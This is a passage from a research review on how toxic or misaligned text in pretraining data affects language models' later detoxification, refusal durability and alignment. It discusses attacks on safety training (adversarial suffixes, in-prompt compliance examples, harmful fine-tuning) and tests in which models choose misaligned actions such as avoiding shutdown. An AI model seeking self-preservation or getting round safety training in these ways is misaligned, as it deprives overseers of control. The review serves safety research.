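Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in very small networks. Each network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h = Wx$, then tries to rebuild $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + c)$, where $c$ is a learned offset and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When all the features were active most of the time, a network with five features and two dimensions represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the network represented more of them. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with each other, and a negative offset followed by ReLU removes small amounts of interference.

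The change from one arrangement to another can be abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues call it a phase change. They also warn that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

They mostly made all features equally rare, whereas adding 4chan text makes one group of features more common. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied unequal frequencies in the same kind of network, with 10,000 features. Leaving a feature out causes an error roughly proportional to how often the feature occurs. Including it causes interference, which shrinks as the network gets wider. The network therefore represents common features first and rare ones last. Among the features it represents, the more common ones get more space and suffer less interference.

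If toxicity behaves like one of these features, a model trained on very clean text may barely represent it, and more toxic text would make its representation more separate from those of other features. Guo and colleagues found that narrow networks represent some features strongly and others hardly at all, with a clear gap between the two groups. A single feature's representation could therefore have a threshold as the feature becomes more frequent, even if the total number of represented features grows smoothly.

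Their results also suggest a test of the superposition explanation. The width a model needs to represent every feature grows roughly as $E \log(N/E)$, where $N$ is the number of features and $E$ is the average number active at once. Beyond that width, interference falls in inverse proportion to width. A wide enough model should therefore represent toxicity fairly well even from a small dose, and gain less from extra toxic text. If the benefit of 4chan text stayed as large in much bigger models, superposition would be less likely to explain it.

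### Measuring entanglement

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. Opposite directions count as fully entangled, because pushing the activations along one also moves them along the other. More generally, a push of length $d$ along $v_i$ moves the activations by $d\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$ along $v_j$. At an overlap of 0.8, steering away from toxicity would shift the other feature by 80% as much.

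Three features in a plane show the trade-off. If their lines are evenly spaced, 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are instead 20 degrees apart, the third can be 80 degrees from both. The third feature's entanglement then drops to 0.17, while the other two rise to 0.94. Making one feature easier to steer can therefore make its neighbors harder to steer.

The Welch bound, a result from signal processing, limits how well a whole set of features can do. For $N$ features in $M$ dimensions,

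$$\max_i \mathcal{E}_i \ge \sqrt{\frac{N - M}{(N - 1)M}}.$$

With 12 features in 4 dimensions, the bound is $\sqrt{8/44} \approx 0.43$. Reaching it would require every pair of features to overlap equally, but at most six lines can do that in four dimensions. The best possible arrangement of 12 lines has a largest overlap of 0.5.

### The toy transformer

Li and colleagues used these numbers of features and dimensions in their toy experiment. They generated training data from three cyclic Markov chains, simple random processes that step through the same four symbols according to different rules. Each chain has four characteristic sequences, and each sequence counts as one feature, for a total of 12. They trained four-layer transformers with only four dimensions for the main activations, so the features had to overlap. One chain supplied less data than the others, and the size of this gap varied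 across datasets. They trained ten models with different random seeds on each dataset.

Linear probes fitted to the activations gave the features' directions. When the underrepresented chain supplied very little data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply and approached the average of the other features. That average was about 0.8, so even the well-represented features were still far from the best possible arrangement.

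The chains share their symbols and differ only in their rules, so this experiment shows that frequency alone can change how separate a feature is. This result and the small gain in probe accuracy in the larger models both support the idea that toxicity becomes more distinct as the amount of toxic text increases.

The experiment measures only geometry. Li and colleagues did not steer the toy models or test whether lower entanglement made a feature easier to suppress. The 4chan results also include gains from prompting and DPO, neither of which pushes activations along a chosen direction. Better-separated features could plausibly help those methods too, but the toy experiment provides no evidence that they do.

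Real concepts may also be harder to recover with a linear method. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes overlapping features that a linear decoder can recover from those that require a nonlinear one. ITI depends on linear probes, so it would gain little if more toxic text improved only representations that require a nonlinear decoder.

The toy model also doesn't explain why steering works less well above a dose of 10%. Entanglement fell as data for the scarce chain increased, then approached the level of the other features. That pattern could make $e$ rise and level off, with growing base toxicity producing the upturn, but it doesn't explain why $e$ itself would fall. Li and colleagues don't settle on a mechanism, and they leave the relationship between the number of features, model size and entanglement to future work.

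Toxicity may stop behaving like a single feature when toxic text is plentiful, though this is untested. A model that has seen many forum posts might develop separate directions for slurs, threats, sexual insults and conspiracy theories. Steering along one direction would then miss more of the toxicity, even though each kind had become easier to recognize. Researchers could test this by steering the 20% and 25% models along several directions at once. If that removed the upturn but barely changed the 10% model, the split into separate directions would be a good explanation.

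### When fine-tuning spills over

Overlapping directions are one form of entanglement. Two behaviors can also depend on the same parts of a network, so that training against one damages the other. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in a two-layer transformer that had to copy either the first or the last of five symbols, with four worked examples showing which.

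Some models were pretrained on equal amounts of two tasks throughout. Others began with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an equal mixture. Each model was then trained to refuse one of the tasks. The models pretrained on an equal mixture throughout also began refusing the task they were supposed to keep performing, at least for a while, but the models that began with 90% of one task mostly did not.

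Disabling the second attention layer showed why. In the models trained on equal amounts, accuracy on the two tasks fell to 51.9% and 42.9%, so both tasks depended on that layer. In the models trained on a changing mixture, accuracy fell to about 2% on copying the first symbol but stayed at 99.1% on copying the last. These models had learned partly separate mechanisms for the two tasks, and refusal training could target one of them.

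In a follow-up, Bruijns and colleagues trained models on constant 15/85 and 85/15 mixtures of the two tasks. These models showed less spillover than those trained on equal amounts of each. As either task's share rises from 15% to 50% to 85%, spillover rises and then falls, forming an inverted U. Changing the proportions of a constant mixture can thus produce a turning point in how selectively fine-tuning works.

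This result may not explain the 4chan curve, even when combined with the toy transformer, where very scarce features were more entangled. Together, they suggest that toxicity might be hard to isolate when it is very rare, easier at a moderate share, and harder again as toxic and ordinary text approach equal shares. But the copying models still had fairly separate mechanisms at 15%, while steered toxicity in the 4chan experiment was already rising once the 4chan share passed 10%. The copying tasks also differ from toxicity because they require conflicting answers to the same input.

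The evidence for separate mechanisms is also weaker in slightly deeper networks. Across many training settings, the correlation between how specialized a model's parts were and how far refusals spilled over was −0.70 in two-layer models and −0.21 in four-layer models. Both correlations have the expected sign, but specialization explains only about 4% of the variation in spillover in the four-layer models, and language models have far more layers.

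### The same total at different times

A second experiment in the same study shows that the result depends on more than the total dose. Bruijns and colleagues created an artificial language of short personal profiles with five rules, one of which was that anyone named Alice must work as a builder. A "misaligned" sentence is one that breaks a rule. They pretrained four-layer transformers on two schedules that both averaged 40% misaligned sentences. One kept the share constant, while the other held it at 5% for a short period and then raised it steadily to 80%. Both ended with fine-tuning on sentences that followed the rules.

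After fine-tuning, models from both schedules almost never broke the rules when generating freely. But on 250 prompts that each triggered a particular rule and required the word it governed, models on the rising schedule assigned much less probability to misaligned answers than the other models did, even though the two groups had been at similar levels before fine-tuning. Both schedules contained the same total amount of bad data, and each was run with 20 random seeds.

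Three control schedules help to explain the difference:

| Share of misaligned sentences in pretraining | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Constant 5% | about as good as the rising schedule |
| Constant 80% | poor |
| Falling from 80% to 5% | about as poor as constant 80% |

Early exposure mattered most. Models trained on the rising schedule did well even though it ended with mostly misaligned data, while those on the falling schedule did badly despite ending with mostly clean data. The rising-schedule models depended more on the first layer's attention to the word that triggers a rule. Weights in that layer settle early in training, which may be why a clean start had a lasting effect.

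Unlike the study by Sam and colleagues, this experiment can separate timing from amount, because it holds the total fixed. A dose-response curve therefore belongs to one training schedule, and a sweep that scattered the toxic text evenly could have a different turning point from one that added it late. (It could also have none.)

The constant schedules provide no evidence that a moderate dose helps. Models with 5% misaligned data did better after fine-tuning than models with 40%. But the experiment included no model trained without misaligned data, so it can't rule out that a small dose is better than none. Misaligned sentences also replaced good ones, unlike in the 4chan experiment.

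### A possible cost of exposure

Steered toxicity measures how well developers can suppress a behavior, but not how easily later training might bring it back. A model with a clear representation of bad behavior could be easier to push both toward that behavior and away from it.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. To control the pretraining data, they built an artificial world of symbol sequences with eight domains and 12 training tasks. Each task has two valid answers, one of which they labeled misaligned. The labels carry no moral content. In one task, for example, the aligned answer is the last step of a sequence and the misaligned answer is the first.

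They pretrained four models the size of GPT-2 small, with misaligned answers making up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples. They then trained all four to give aligned answers in every domain and task. Finally, they fine-tuned each model for eight steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers everywhere else.

| Task used for the final fine-tuning | Misaligned answers elsewhere, 32.5% dose | Misaligned answers elsewhere, 100% dose | Rate elsewhere relative to the fine-tuned case |
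|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 15–18% at all doses | 15–18% at all doses | 0.27–0.31 at all doses |
| Hardest | about 7% | about 15% | from 0.20 to 0.37 |

For the hardest task, the spread of misalignment roughly doubled. Better fine-tuning on the target task can't alone explain this, because the target's own rate rose only from about 35% to 41%, based on dividing the rates by the ratios in the last column. Askin and colleagues suggest that for a hard task, a model needs to see the misaligned answers in pretraining to build representations that later let misalignment spread.

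Li and colleagues propose nearly the same mechanism, but with the opposite consequence for safety. If exposure creates a general representation of a behavior, detoxification can use it to suppress the behavior broadly, and harmful fine-tuning can use it to spread the behavior. The 4chan experiment tested only the suppression of toxicity. A natural next step would be to fine-tune both the detoxified clean and 10% models on a small set of toxic examples and compare how quickly and widely toxicity returns.

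Two limitations make the doubling less certain. The study pretrained only one model per dose, so it cannot measure how much the results vary between runs. It also measured spread as the raw rate of misaligned answers, without subtracting the rate before the final fine-tuning. If alignment training worked less well on models with more misaligned pretraining data, some of the increase could have existed before that fine-tuning. The flat result for the easiest task makes a large effect of this kind less likely, since both sets of runs started from the same four aligned models.

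The doses are also much higher than in the 4chan experiment, and no model had a dose of zero. The curve for the hardest task rises between 32.5% and 100%, but it could have any shape below 32.5%, the range in which a developer would choose how much bad text to keep. Askin and colleagues limit their finding to synthetic data and consider the same sweep in natural language too expensive for a single study.

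## Comparisons of pretraining with and without the bad text

Large experiments with natural text usually compare a corpus without the bad text to one with the amount found on the web, and sometimes to one with rewritten or extra text. They rarely test a range of doses, mainly because each run takes so much compute. In *Alignment Pretraining*, which used models of 6.9 billion parameters, each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, nearly nine times the total for all 12 runs of the 4chan sweep.

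A comparison of two corpora can refute the rule that less bad text is always better. Let $f(0)$ be the harm measured in a model trained on none of the bad text, and $f(d)$ the harm at some dose $d$. If $f(0) > f(d)$, the curve must fall somewhere between the two doses, so the rule is false. But the curve may or may not rise again, and its lowest point could be below $d$ or far above it. A third dose helps if the middle dose produces the least harm, because a continuous curve must then have a low point between the outer two. The three corpora must differ in the amount of one kind of text, since a corpus with a different kind would add a second comparison, not a third point on the curve.

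In 2023, Longpre and colleagues found that filtering pretraining data made models less toxic but also worse at identifying toxicity. They advised developers to decide whether low toxicity or the ability to identify it mattered more for their purposes. They also found that fine-tuning reduced the effects of such data choices but did not eliminate them. Researchers later asked whether models that have seen bad text are also easier to make safe.

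### Safe, raw and rewritten text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' scores so that little harmful text would slip through. They then compared five versions of the training data:

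| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0, plus rewritten versions of text with scores 1–3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text with scores 4–5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The table reports it after two further rounds of training. The first taught the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and afterwards they all did similarly well. The second used GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Training on harmless data like this, even though it is unrelated to safety, often makes a model refuse less. The table shows how well the safety training held up after this second round, whereas the 4chan experiment measured how well detoxification worked.

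Surprisingly, removing everything with a score above 0 raised the attack success rate by 5 points (first two rows). Maini and colleagues suggest that a model does not learn how to respond to unsafe patterns if it has never seen them.

The gap is too small to be reliable. If each model had answered 1,000 independent requests, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, not counting variation between pretraining runs. The study appears to have trained one model per version of the data.

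It is also unclear which part of the missing text mattered. One page the researchers chose to rewrite was a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which recorded the crime without endorsing it. A corpus limited to a score of 0 therefore lacks much ordinary discussion of violence and prejudice, as well as the abuse. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that training only on a safe subset risks losing significant factual coverage. The 5 points could come from that loss, and if so, a corpus that kept the discussion but not the abuse might do as well as the raw one.

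The harmful text in the last three rows is rewritten rather than raw, so these rows do not extend the curve to higher doses. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote the milder material in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, adding context about why it is sensitive. The lynching caption became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The worst material became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. For the moral education data, the same kind of model turned those dialogues into articles like those on educational websites.

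Comparing the first and third rows is the most informative. The model that saw rewritten harmful text did 5.2 points better than the one that saw the raw version. If exposure to harmful subjects makes safety training last, the exposure does not have to come from raw text. The refusals lowered the rate by another 8.5 points, but they closely resemble the behavior that the test rewards, so practice at refusing may explain much of that drop. Moral education lowered it by 5.1 points. (Maini and colleagues call this the largest gain, but their own figures give the refusals a larger one.)

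In one part of the study, the researchers inserted a special warning marker at 3%, 5% or 10% of the positions in harmful passages. The attack success rate was lowest at 5%. If the differences are real, there is a turning point somewhere between 3% and 10%. But the dose here is the density of warnings, and the amount of harmful text stayed the same.

The marker also allows a text generation method called SafeBeam, which keeps several candidate continuations and, at every step, discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning marker. After math training, the attack success rate was about 8% when the marker was in pretraining and about 30% when it was introduced only during instruction tuning. Labeled harmful text therefore helped more in pretraining than in instruction tuning, which fits the idea that models learn to separate harmful from harmless text during pretraining.

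Harmless math problems are a mild test of durability. *Deep Ignorance* reports a harsher one on two models that Maini and colleagues released, a baseline and a model described as filtered. The researchers graded answers to 250 harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful compliance:

| Attack | Baseline | "Filtered" model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
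| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | 0.55 | 0.56 |

*Deep Ignorance* interprets this as evidence that filtering does little to prevent toxicity or a willingness to comply, but the file name of the "filtered" model refers to rewritten text for scores 1–3, refusals for scores 4–5, and marker data. If the name is accurate, the model received nearly the full treatment, and the comparison provides little evidence about filtering alone. It suggests that rewritten text and refusals help against ordinary requests but not against someone who deliberately retrains the model. They may even make the model more likely to imitate bad examples in a prompt.

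### Later starts and smaller doses

Sam and colleagues studied timing using the same model size and the same kinds of rewritten text, refusals and markers, which they introduced after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. The model labeled 100% never received them and corresponds to the safe-only row in the table from Maini and colleagues.

Which start worked best depended on how the model generated text. "Ordinary sampling" in the next table means choosing each token at random from the ten most likely ones, weighted by their probabilities:

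| What the researchers tested | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on math | about 20% | 0% |
| Under an optimized attack | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

In the optimized attack, an algorithm searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. The advantage of an early start with SafeBeam disappears under this attack, and Sam and colleagues do not explain why.

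They offer a plausible explanation for the other SafeBeam results. SafeBeam works only if the model predicts the warning marker at the right moments, and more training with the marker should make those predictions more reliable. Ordinary sampling does not use the marker, so it does not benefit directly from better predictions. They also suggest that safety material may work better after a model has learned the basics of language, because training on it earlier could produce shallow habits.

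The smaller dose that comes with a later start remains a competing explanation. If the added material's share of the mixture is the same in each run once it starts, the total dose is proportional to the number of tokens that remain:

| Start | Tokens left to train on (billions) | Dose relative to a start at 0% | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 100% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 480 | 80% | 10.0% |
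| 60% | 240 | 40% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 6.0% |

On this reading, ordinary sampling from the base model was safest at 40% to 80% of the full dose, while SafeBeam was safest at the full dose. The same models would then have a turning point under ordinary sampling and perhaps none under SafeBeam. SafeBeam depends more directly on recognizing harmful text, one of the two opposing effects described earlier, so better recognition could keep improving its results at doses where ordinary sampling no longer benefits.

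A run with the material present from the start at 40% of its usual density could help separate the effect of timing from that of amount, because the model would see as much of the material in total as the one that first saw it 60% of the way through pretraining. If the two models were equally safe, the amount would be enough to explain the results, but if the late-start model were safer, timing would matter too. Repeating the pretraining runs would also be useful, because the error bands for ordinary sampling come from five rounds of generating text with the same models and so don't capture variation between pretraining runs.

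The doses in this experiment consist of rewrites, refusals and passages with warnings, and no condition adds back the raw text without a warning. Even a well-supported turning point in the curve would therefore show how much safety instruction to include, not how much abusive text to leave in a corpus.

The last column of the table supports the worry about lost knowledge. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, the safe-only model answered less than half as many questions correctly as the model that had the extra material from the start. Differences on most of the other benchmarks were small, and the safe-only model averaged 36.1% across seven benchmarks, compared with 37.2% for the other model. Still, the safe-only models in both studies may be less safe partly because they know less about the world, including the subjects of harmful requests.

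### Text about misaligned AI

*Alignment Pretraining* deals with a different kind of bad text, namely stories, articles and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seek power. The researchers trained models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data in a stage called midtraining. For the filtered model, they used lists of blocked terms to remove about 9% of the pretraining data and 8% of the midtraining data, and replaced what they removed by repeating documents that passed the filter. For another model, they kept all the data and added synthetic documents about misaligned AI, which made up roughly 1% of the tokens in each stage.

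Each test gave the model a short scenario with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned action would always appeal to an AI with goals of its own, for example because it would avoid a shutdown. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The table gives the results for the scenarios based on articles, before and after post-training with SFT and DPO. The post-training results are from tests without a system prompt (an instruction that tells the model what role to play).

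| Pretraining text about AI | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices, after post-training | Fraction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | under 1% |
| Natural amount | 44.7% | 34.9% | 22% |
| Natural, plus misaligned AI throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 47% |
| Natural, plus misaligned AI in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 34% |
| Natural, plus misaligned AI at the very end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 38% |

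In the first three base models, the rate of misaligned choices rises with the amount of text about misaligned AI. After post-training, the model trained on the most such text is the least misaligned of the three. The researchers suggest the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. The fraction of misaligned choices that post-training removes also rises across the three rows, but these percentages are approximate because the base and post-trained tests used different prompts.

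The five post-trained models ranked in the same order under all four versions of the system prompt and on 1,503 scenarios taken from textbooks, for which the researchers had generated no synthetic documents. On the textbook scenarios, the misaligned documents hardly changed the base model's rate (39.6% without them and 40.1% with them). After post-training, the rates were 29.2% without them and 19.0% with them.

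The first three post-trained results should not be drawn as one curve, because they involve two different kinds of text. The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, while the synthetic documents describe specific scenarios much like those in the test. The natural text made the final model slightly worse (from 30.8% to 34.9%) and the synthetic text made it better (down to 26.9%), and these may be separate effects. A single curve through the three results would be an inverted U, the opposite of the 4chan curve.

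The results from adding misaligned documents late in training are evidence against a simple version of the exposure theory. When these documents appeared only in midtraining or in a final billion tokens of extra training, the post-trained models were about 10 points more misaligned than the post-trained model with no synthetic documents. Post-training removed a larger fraction of the misalignment in the models with late documents, but their starting rates were much higher.

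This comparison again changes both timing and amount. The late-insertion models saw about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, while the model exposed throughout saw 5.5 billion. The results could mean that late exposure is harmful, or that a small dose is worse than either none or a large one. In Bruijns and colleagues' artificial language, a mostly clean start followed by mostly bad text did little damage. That makes it harder to attribute the results to late placement alone, though the two settings are very different.

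The model that had seen misaligned documents throughout pretraining also unexpectedly became much less misaligned before post-training, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of such documents stayed the same. The midtraining-only model received the same mixture during midtraining and finished that stage at 67.2%, compared with 50.8% for the model with earlier exposure. The researchers found no obvious error in the setup and have no explanation. The models also first received a large set of multiple-choice questions in midtraining, so the test may have measured their tendencies poorly before then, but that would not explain why their final midtraining scores differed so much.

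This gap means that whatever made the early-exposure model less misaligned was already having an effect during midtraining, before SFT and DPO. Early exposure might change how a model responds to any later training, in which case the benefit would not depend on training that targets bad behavior.

A bias toward the first answer could account for part of the difference between the post-trained models. The researchers presented every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The model with the natural amount of AI text had the strongest such bias of the models they trained or reused. It would have had to choose by position on about 35% of the questions to turn a true rate of 26.9% into 34.9%. The researchers describe the biases as small, so position bias probably explains only some of the gap.

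Each condition also had only one pretraining run. The reported standard errors, between 1 and 2 points for these post-trained models, measure variation across eight ways of wording and ordering the questions, not variation across random seeds. The researchers could not afford repeats and cite evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds. The wording is unlikely to explain an 8-point advantage on several sets of prompts, but one unusual run could affect the results on all of them.

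For a developer, adding good examples looks more promising than adding bad ones. The same study trained models on synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well:

| Natural text about AI | No synthetic documents | Documents about aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered out | 30.8% | 15.6% |
| Kept | 34.9% | 13.2% |

These are again rates of misaligned choices after post-training, without a system prompt. Adding the aligned documents at least halved the rate, and the model exposed to them made far fewer misaligned choices than the one exposed to misaligned documents. With the aligned documents included, keeping the natural text about AI made little difference. It lowered the rate by 2.4 points in this test and raised it by 2 points when the system prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

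The aligned documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. They present harmful options without depicting harmful conduct, much like the rewritten text and refusals in *Safety Pretraining*. In both studies, the most successful models learned about harmful behavior from text that also showed a better response.

### Experiments that favor cleaner data

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a case in which removing text made a model easier to control. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared three ways of filtering:

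- Document filtering drops every document that a classifier labels as medical.
- Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text, but does not train the model to predict them.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Token removal was by far the most effective method for keeping models from learning medical knowledge. An unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the largest token-removal model, and about 1/30 to do as well as the largest document-filtered model.

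To test how well the models could be controlled, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned chat versions of the largest ones to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests, repeating the fine-tuning with three random seeds. On new questions, the token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The loss-masking model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model generalized poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

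Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-removal model learned to refuse unfamiliar text. After pretraining without any medical words, it could treat their appearance as a signal to refuse. The loss-masking result fits this explanation, because that model had read medical words as context and they would be more familiar to it. A test with linear probes also fits. Larger filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model, but they struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease.

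This kind of control is useful but coarse. A developer could make such a model refuse all questions about a removed subject, but would have trouble getting it to answer some and refuse others. The control also depends on the subject having its own vocabulary. Many insults use only everyday words, so a model trained without those insults would still have seen every word in them.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detoxification for LLM* that developers should detoxify the pretraining corpus, because later interventions cannot completely suppress toxicity that a model learned from it. Their method uses a language model to rewrite hateful statements while keeping as much of the meaning as possible. At each step, it compares the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on the hateful text, and lowers the probability of words that the smaller model favors. It generates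 several versions and picks one that scores well on both low toxicity and similarity to the original.

Further training on the rewritten text reduced GPT2-XL's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts on ToxiGen prompts from 54% to 18% for the kinds of hate that the data covered, and from 40% to 19% for kinds it did not cover. Llama 2 7B's chance fell from 59% to 16% on the covered kinds. Both models' language became less varied, and Llama's text became much harder for a reference model to predict. The toxicity scores may also make the trained models look somewhat better than they are, since the same classifier helped to choose the rewrites and graded the models.

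However, these models had already been pretrained on ordinary web text, including any toxic text it contained. The experiment shows that rewritten hate speech is good material for detoxifying a finished model, but not that a model pretrained on a clean corpus would be less toxic after post-training than one pretrained on a raw corpus. The results are compatible with Li and colleagues' claim, because earlier exposure to toxic text could even have helped the later training work.

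The two sets of rewrites also differ in purpose. Those by Shao and colleagues remove hostility and preserve the rest of the message, while those by Maini and colleagues keep the harmful subject and explain what is wrong with it. If a model needs to recognize hostility to avoid it, the rewrites by Maini and colleagues should be more useful in pretraining. A direct comparison would require pretraining the same model separately on each set.

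### Dangerous knowledge and offensive language

One way to reconcile these results is the distinction in *Deep Ignorance* between knowledge, which filtering can keep out of a model, and propensities, which it may not change. The main comparisons fit this only in part:

| Study | Text that was reduced | Outcome | Effect of having less of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Toxic web pages | Toxic output | Better |
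| Longpre and colleagues | Toxic web pages | Recognition of toxicity | Worse |
| Li and colleagues | 4chan posts (10% to none) | Toxicity after DPO | Worse |
| Maini and colleagues | All text with a harm score above 0 | Refusals after math training | Worse |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Natural text about AI | Aligned choices after post-training | Slightly better |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Text about biological threats | Ignorance after tampering | Better |
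| Rathi and Radford | Medical tokens (removal) | Learning to refuse | Better |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical documents | Learning to refuse | Worse |

Part of the conflict comes from comparing different outcomes. *Deep Ignorance* tests what a model knows, while Maini and colleagues test what it agrees to do. A filtered model might agree to explain how to make a pathogen and then give useless instructions. It would fail a safety test that measures refusals but pass one that measures dangerous knowledge. Both results would be correct, and a developer would need to know which one matters for the harm in question. A lack of knowledge can keep a model from helping someone build a weapon, but it doesn't keep the model from insulting people.

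The medical experiment is the best available test because it removes knowledge and then measures control. If the type of content were decisive, all three filtering methods should have made refusals easier to teach, or at least no harder, but only token removal did. Document filtering made control worse even though the missing text was factual. Maini and colleagues also removed whole documents, so the apparent difference between knowledge and offensive language may partly be a difference between removing tokens and removing documents. The comparison is loose, since the document-filtered medical model refused too much and the safe-only model refused too little.

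The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* is another exception. The filter removed text about how AI systems behave, which is closer to a propensity than to technical knowledge. Yet the filtered model made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, even after post-training. The difference was only 4.1 points without a system prompt, from one run per condition, and the unfiltered model was more biased toward the first answer. This evidence is too weak to refute the distinction between propensities and knowledge, but it doesn't support the idea that filtering always backfires for behavior.

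A better dividing line may be whether the model can recognize the bad material without having seen examples. Medical and biological texts are full of rare terms, so even a model that knows nothing about the subject can easily spot it. Hostility often depends on what ordinary words mean together, so a model probably needs examples to recognize it. Rathi and Radford make a similar point when they argue that their result does not contradict the work on toxicity.

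Researchers could test this explanation with existing methods. They could remove slurs from a corpus token by token, pretrain a model on it, and then train the model to refuse hateful requests. The model should easily learn to refuse requests that contain slurs, because the words would be unfamiliar, but it should gain little on ToxiGen-style statements, nearly all of which contain no profanity. If it improved equally on both, unfamiliar vocabulary would not be the reason. If it improved on neither, the distinction between knowledge and offensive language would look stronger.

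## Experiments that find thresholds

Finding a threshold requires testing several closely spaced doses, so comparing two or three corpora is not enough. The clearest sweep of this kind measures memorized facts rather than toxicity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mix, the models learned almost none of them, even with far more training, but above that share they soon learned many.

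### Biographies in web text

Each biography gives an invented person a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The values are random, so a model cannot infer them from other text. Each time a biography appears in training, its five sentences are in a new order, and each uses one of five wordings. To test a model, Gu and colleagues give it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and count the answer as correct only if it matches exactly. Random guessing would score about 0.4%.

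They trained models of 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each, with 320,000 biographies making up between 10% and 45% of the text. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of at most 3.1 points:

| Share of biographies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 15% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

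Gu and colleagues trained models of 410 million parameters on mixtures containing 1.28 million biographies. Accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, and reached about 80% at a share of 40%. Models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps, though with far fewer biographies and much shorter training. Gu and colleagues also kept the share fixed and varied the model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was near zero in the smallest models and rose quickly to above 60% once the size passed a certain point, which was lower for larger shares.

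Perhaps the models at low shares had simply seen each biography too few times. To check, Gu and colleagues trained at a share of 20% for much longer. The table compares those runs with shorter runs at higher shares. (The appearances in the shorter runs are calculated from their figure of about 100 passes through 320,000 biographies in a 32-billion-token run at a share of 10%.)

| Model size | Share | Training tokens | Appearances of each biography | Accuracy |
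|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 45% | 32 billion | about 450 | 58% |
| 70 million | 20% | 512 billion | about 3,000 | near zero |
| 410 million | 40% | 32 billion | about 100 | about 80% |
| 410 million | 20% | 128 billion | about 200 | near zero |

At both sizes, the model that learned nothing had seen each biography more often than the model that learned most of them.

These runs cannot show whether a model trained at a low share never learns or learns extremely slowly, though the difference matters little to a developer with a limited budget. In the 70M models, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to $1/r$, where $r$ is the share, when the share was above about 40%. At lower shares it grew much faster. Gu and colleagues fitted curves to the times at shares of 30% and above, then extrapolated to 25%. The actual time was more than 2.9 times the power-law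 prediction and more than twice the exponential prediction.

An exact-match score can also create a false threshold. A model might steadily raise the probability of the right answer while some wrong answer stays slightly more likely, and its accuracy would then remain at zero until the order changed. However, Gu and colleagues saw the same jump in validation loss, which registers any gain in the probability of the right answer. The threshold is therefore not just an artifact of the scoring. (A loss curve that is flat and then drops is not convex, which becomes important for data mixing laws.)

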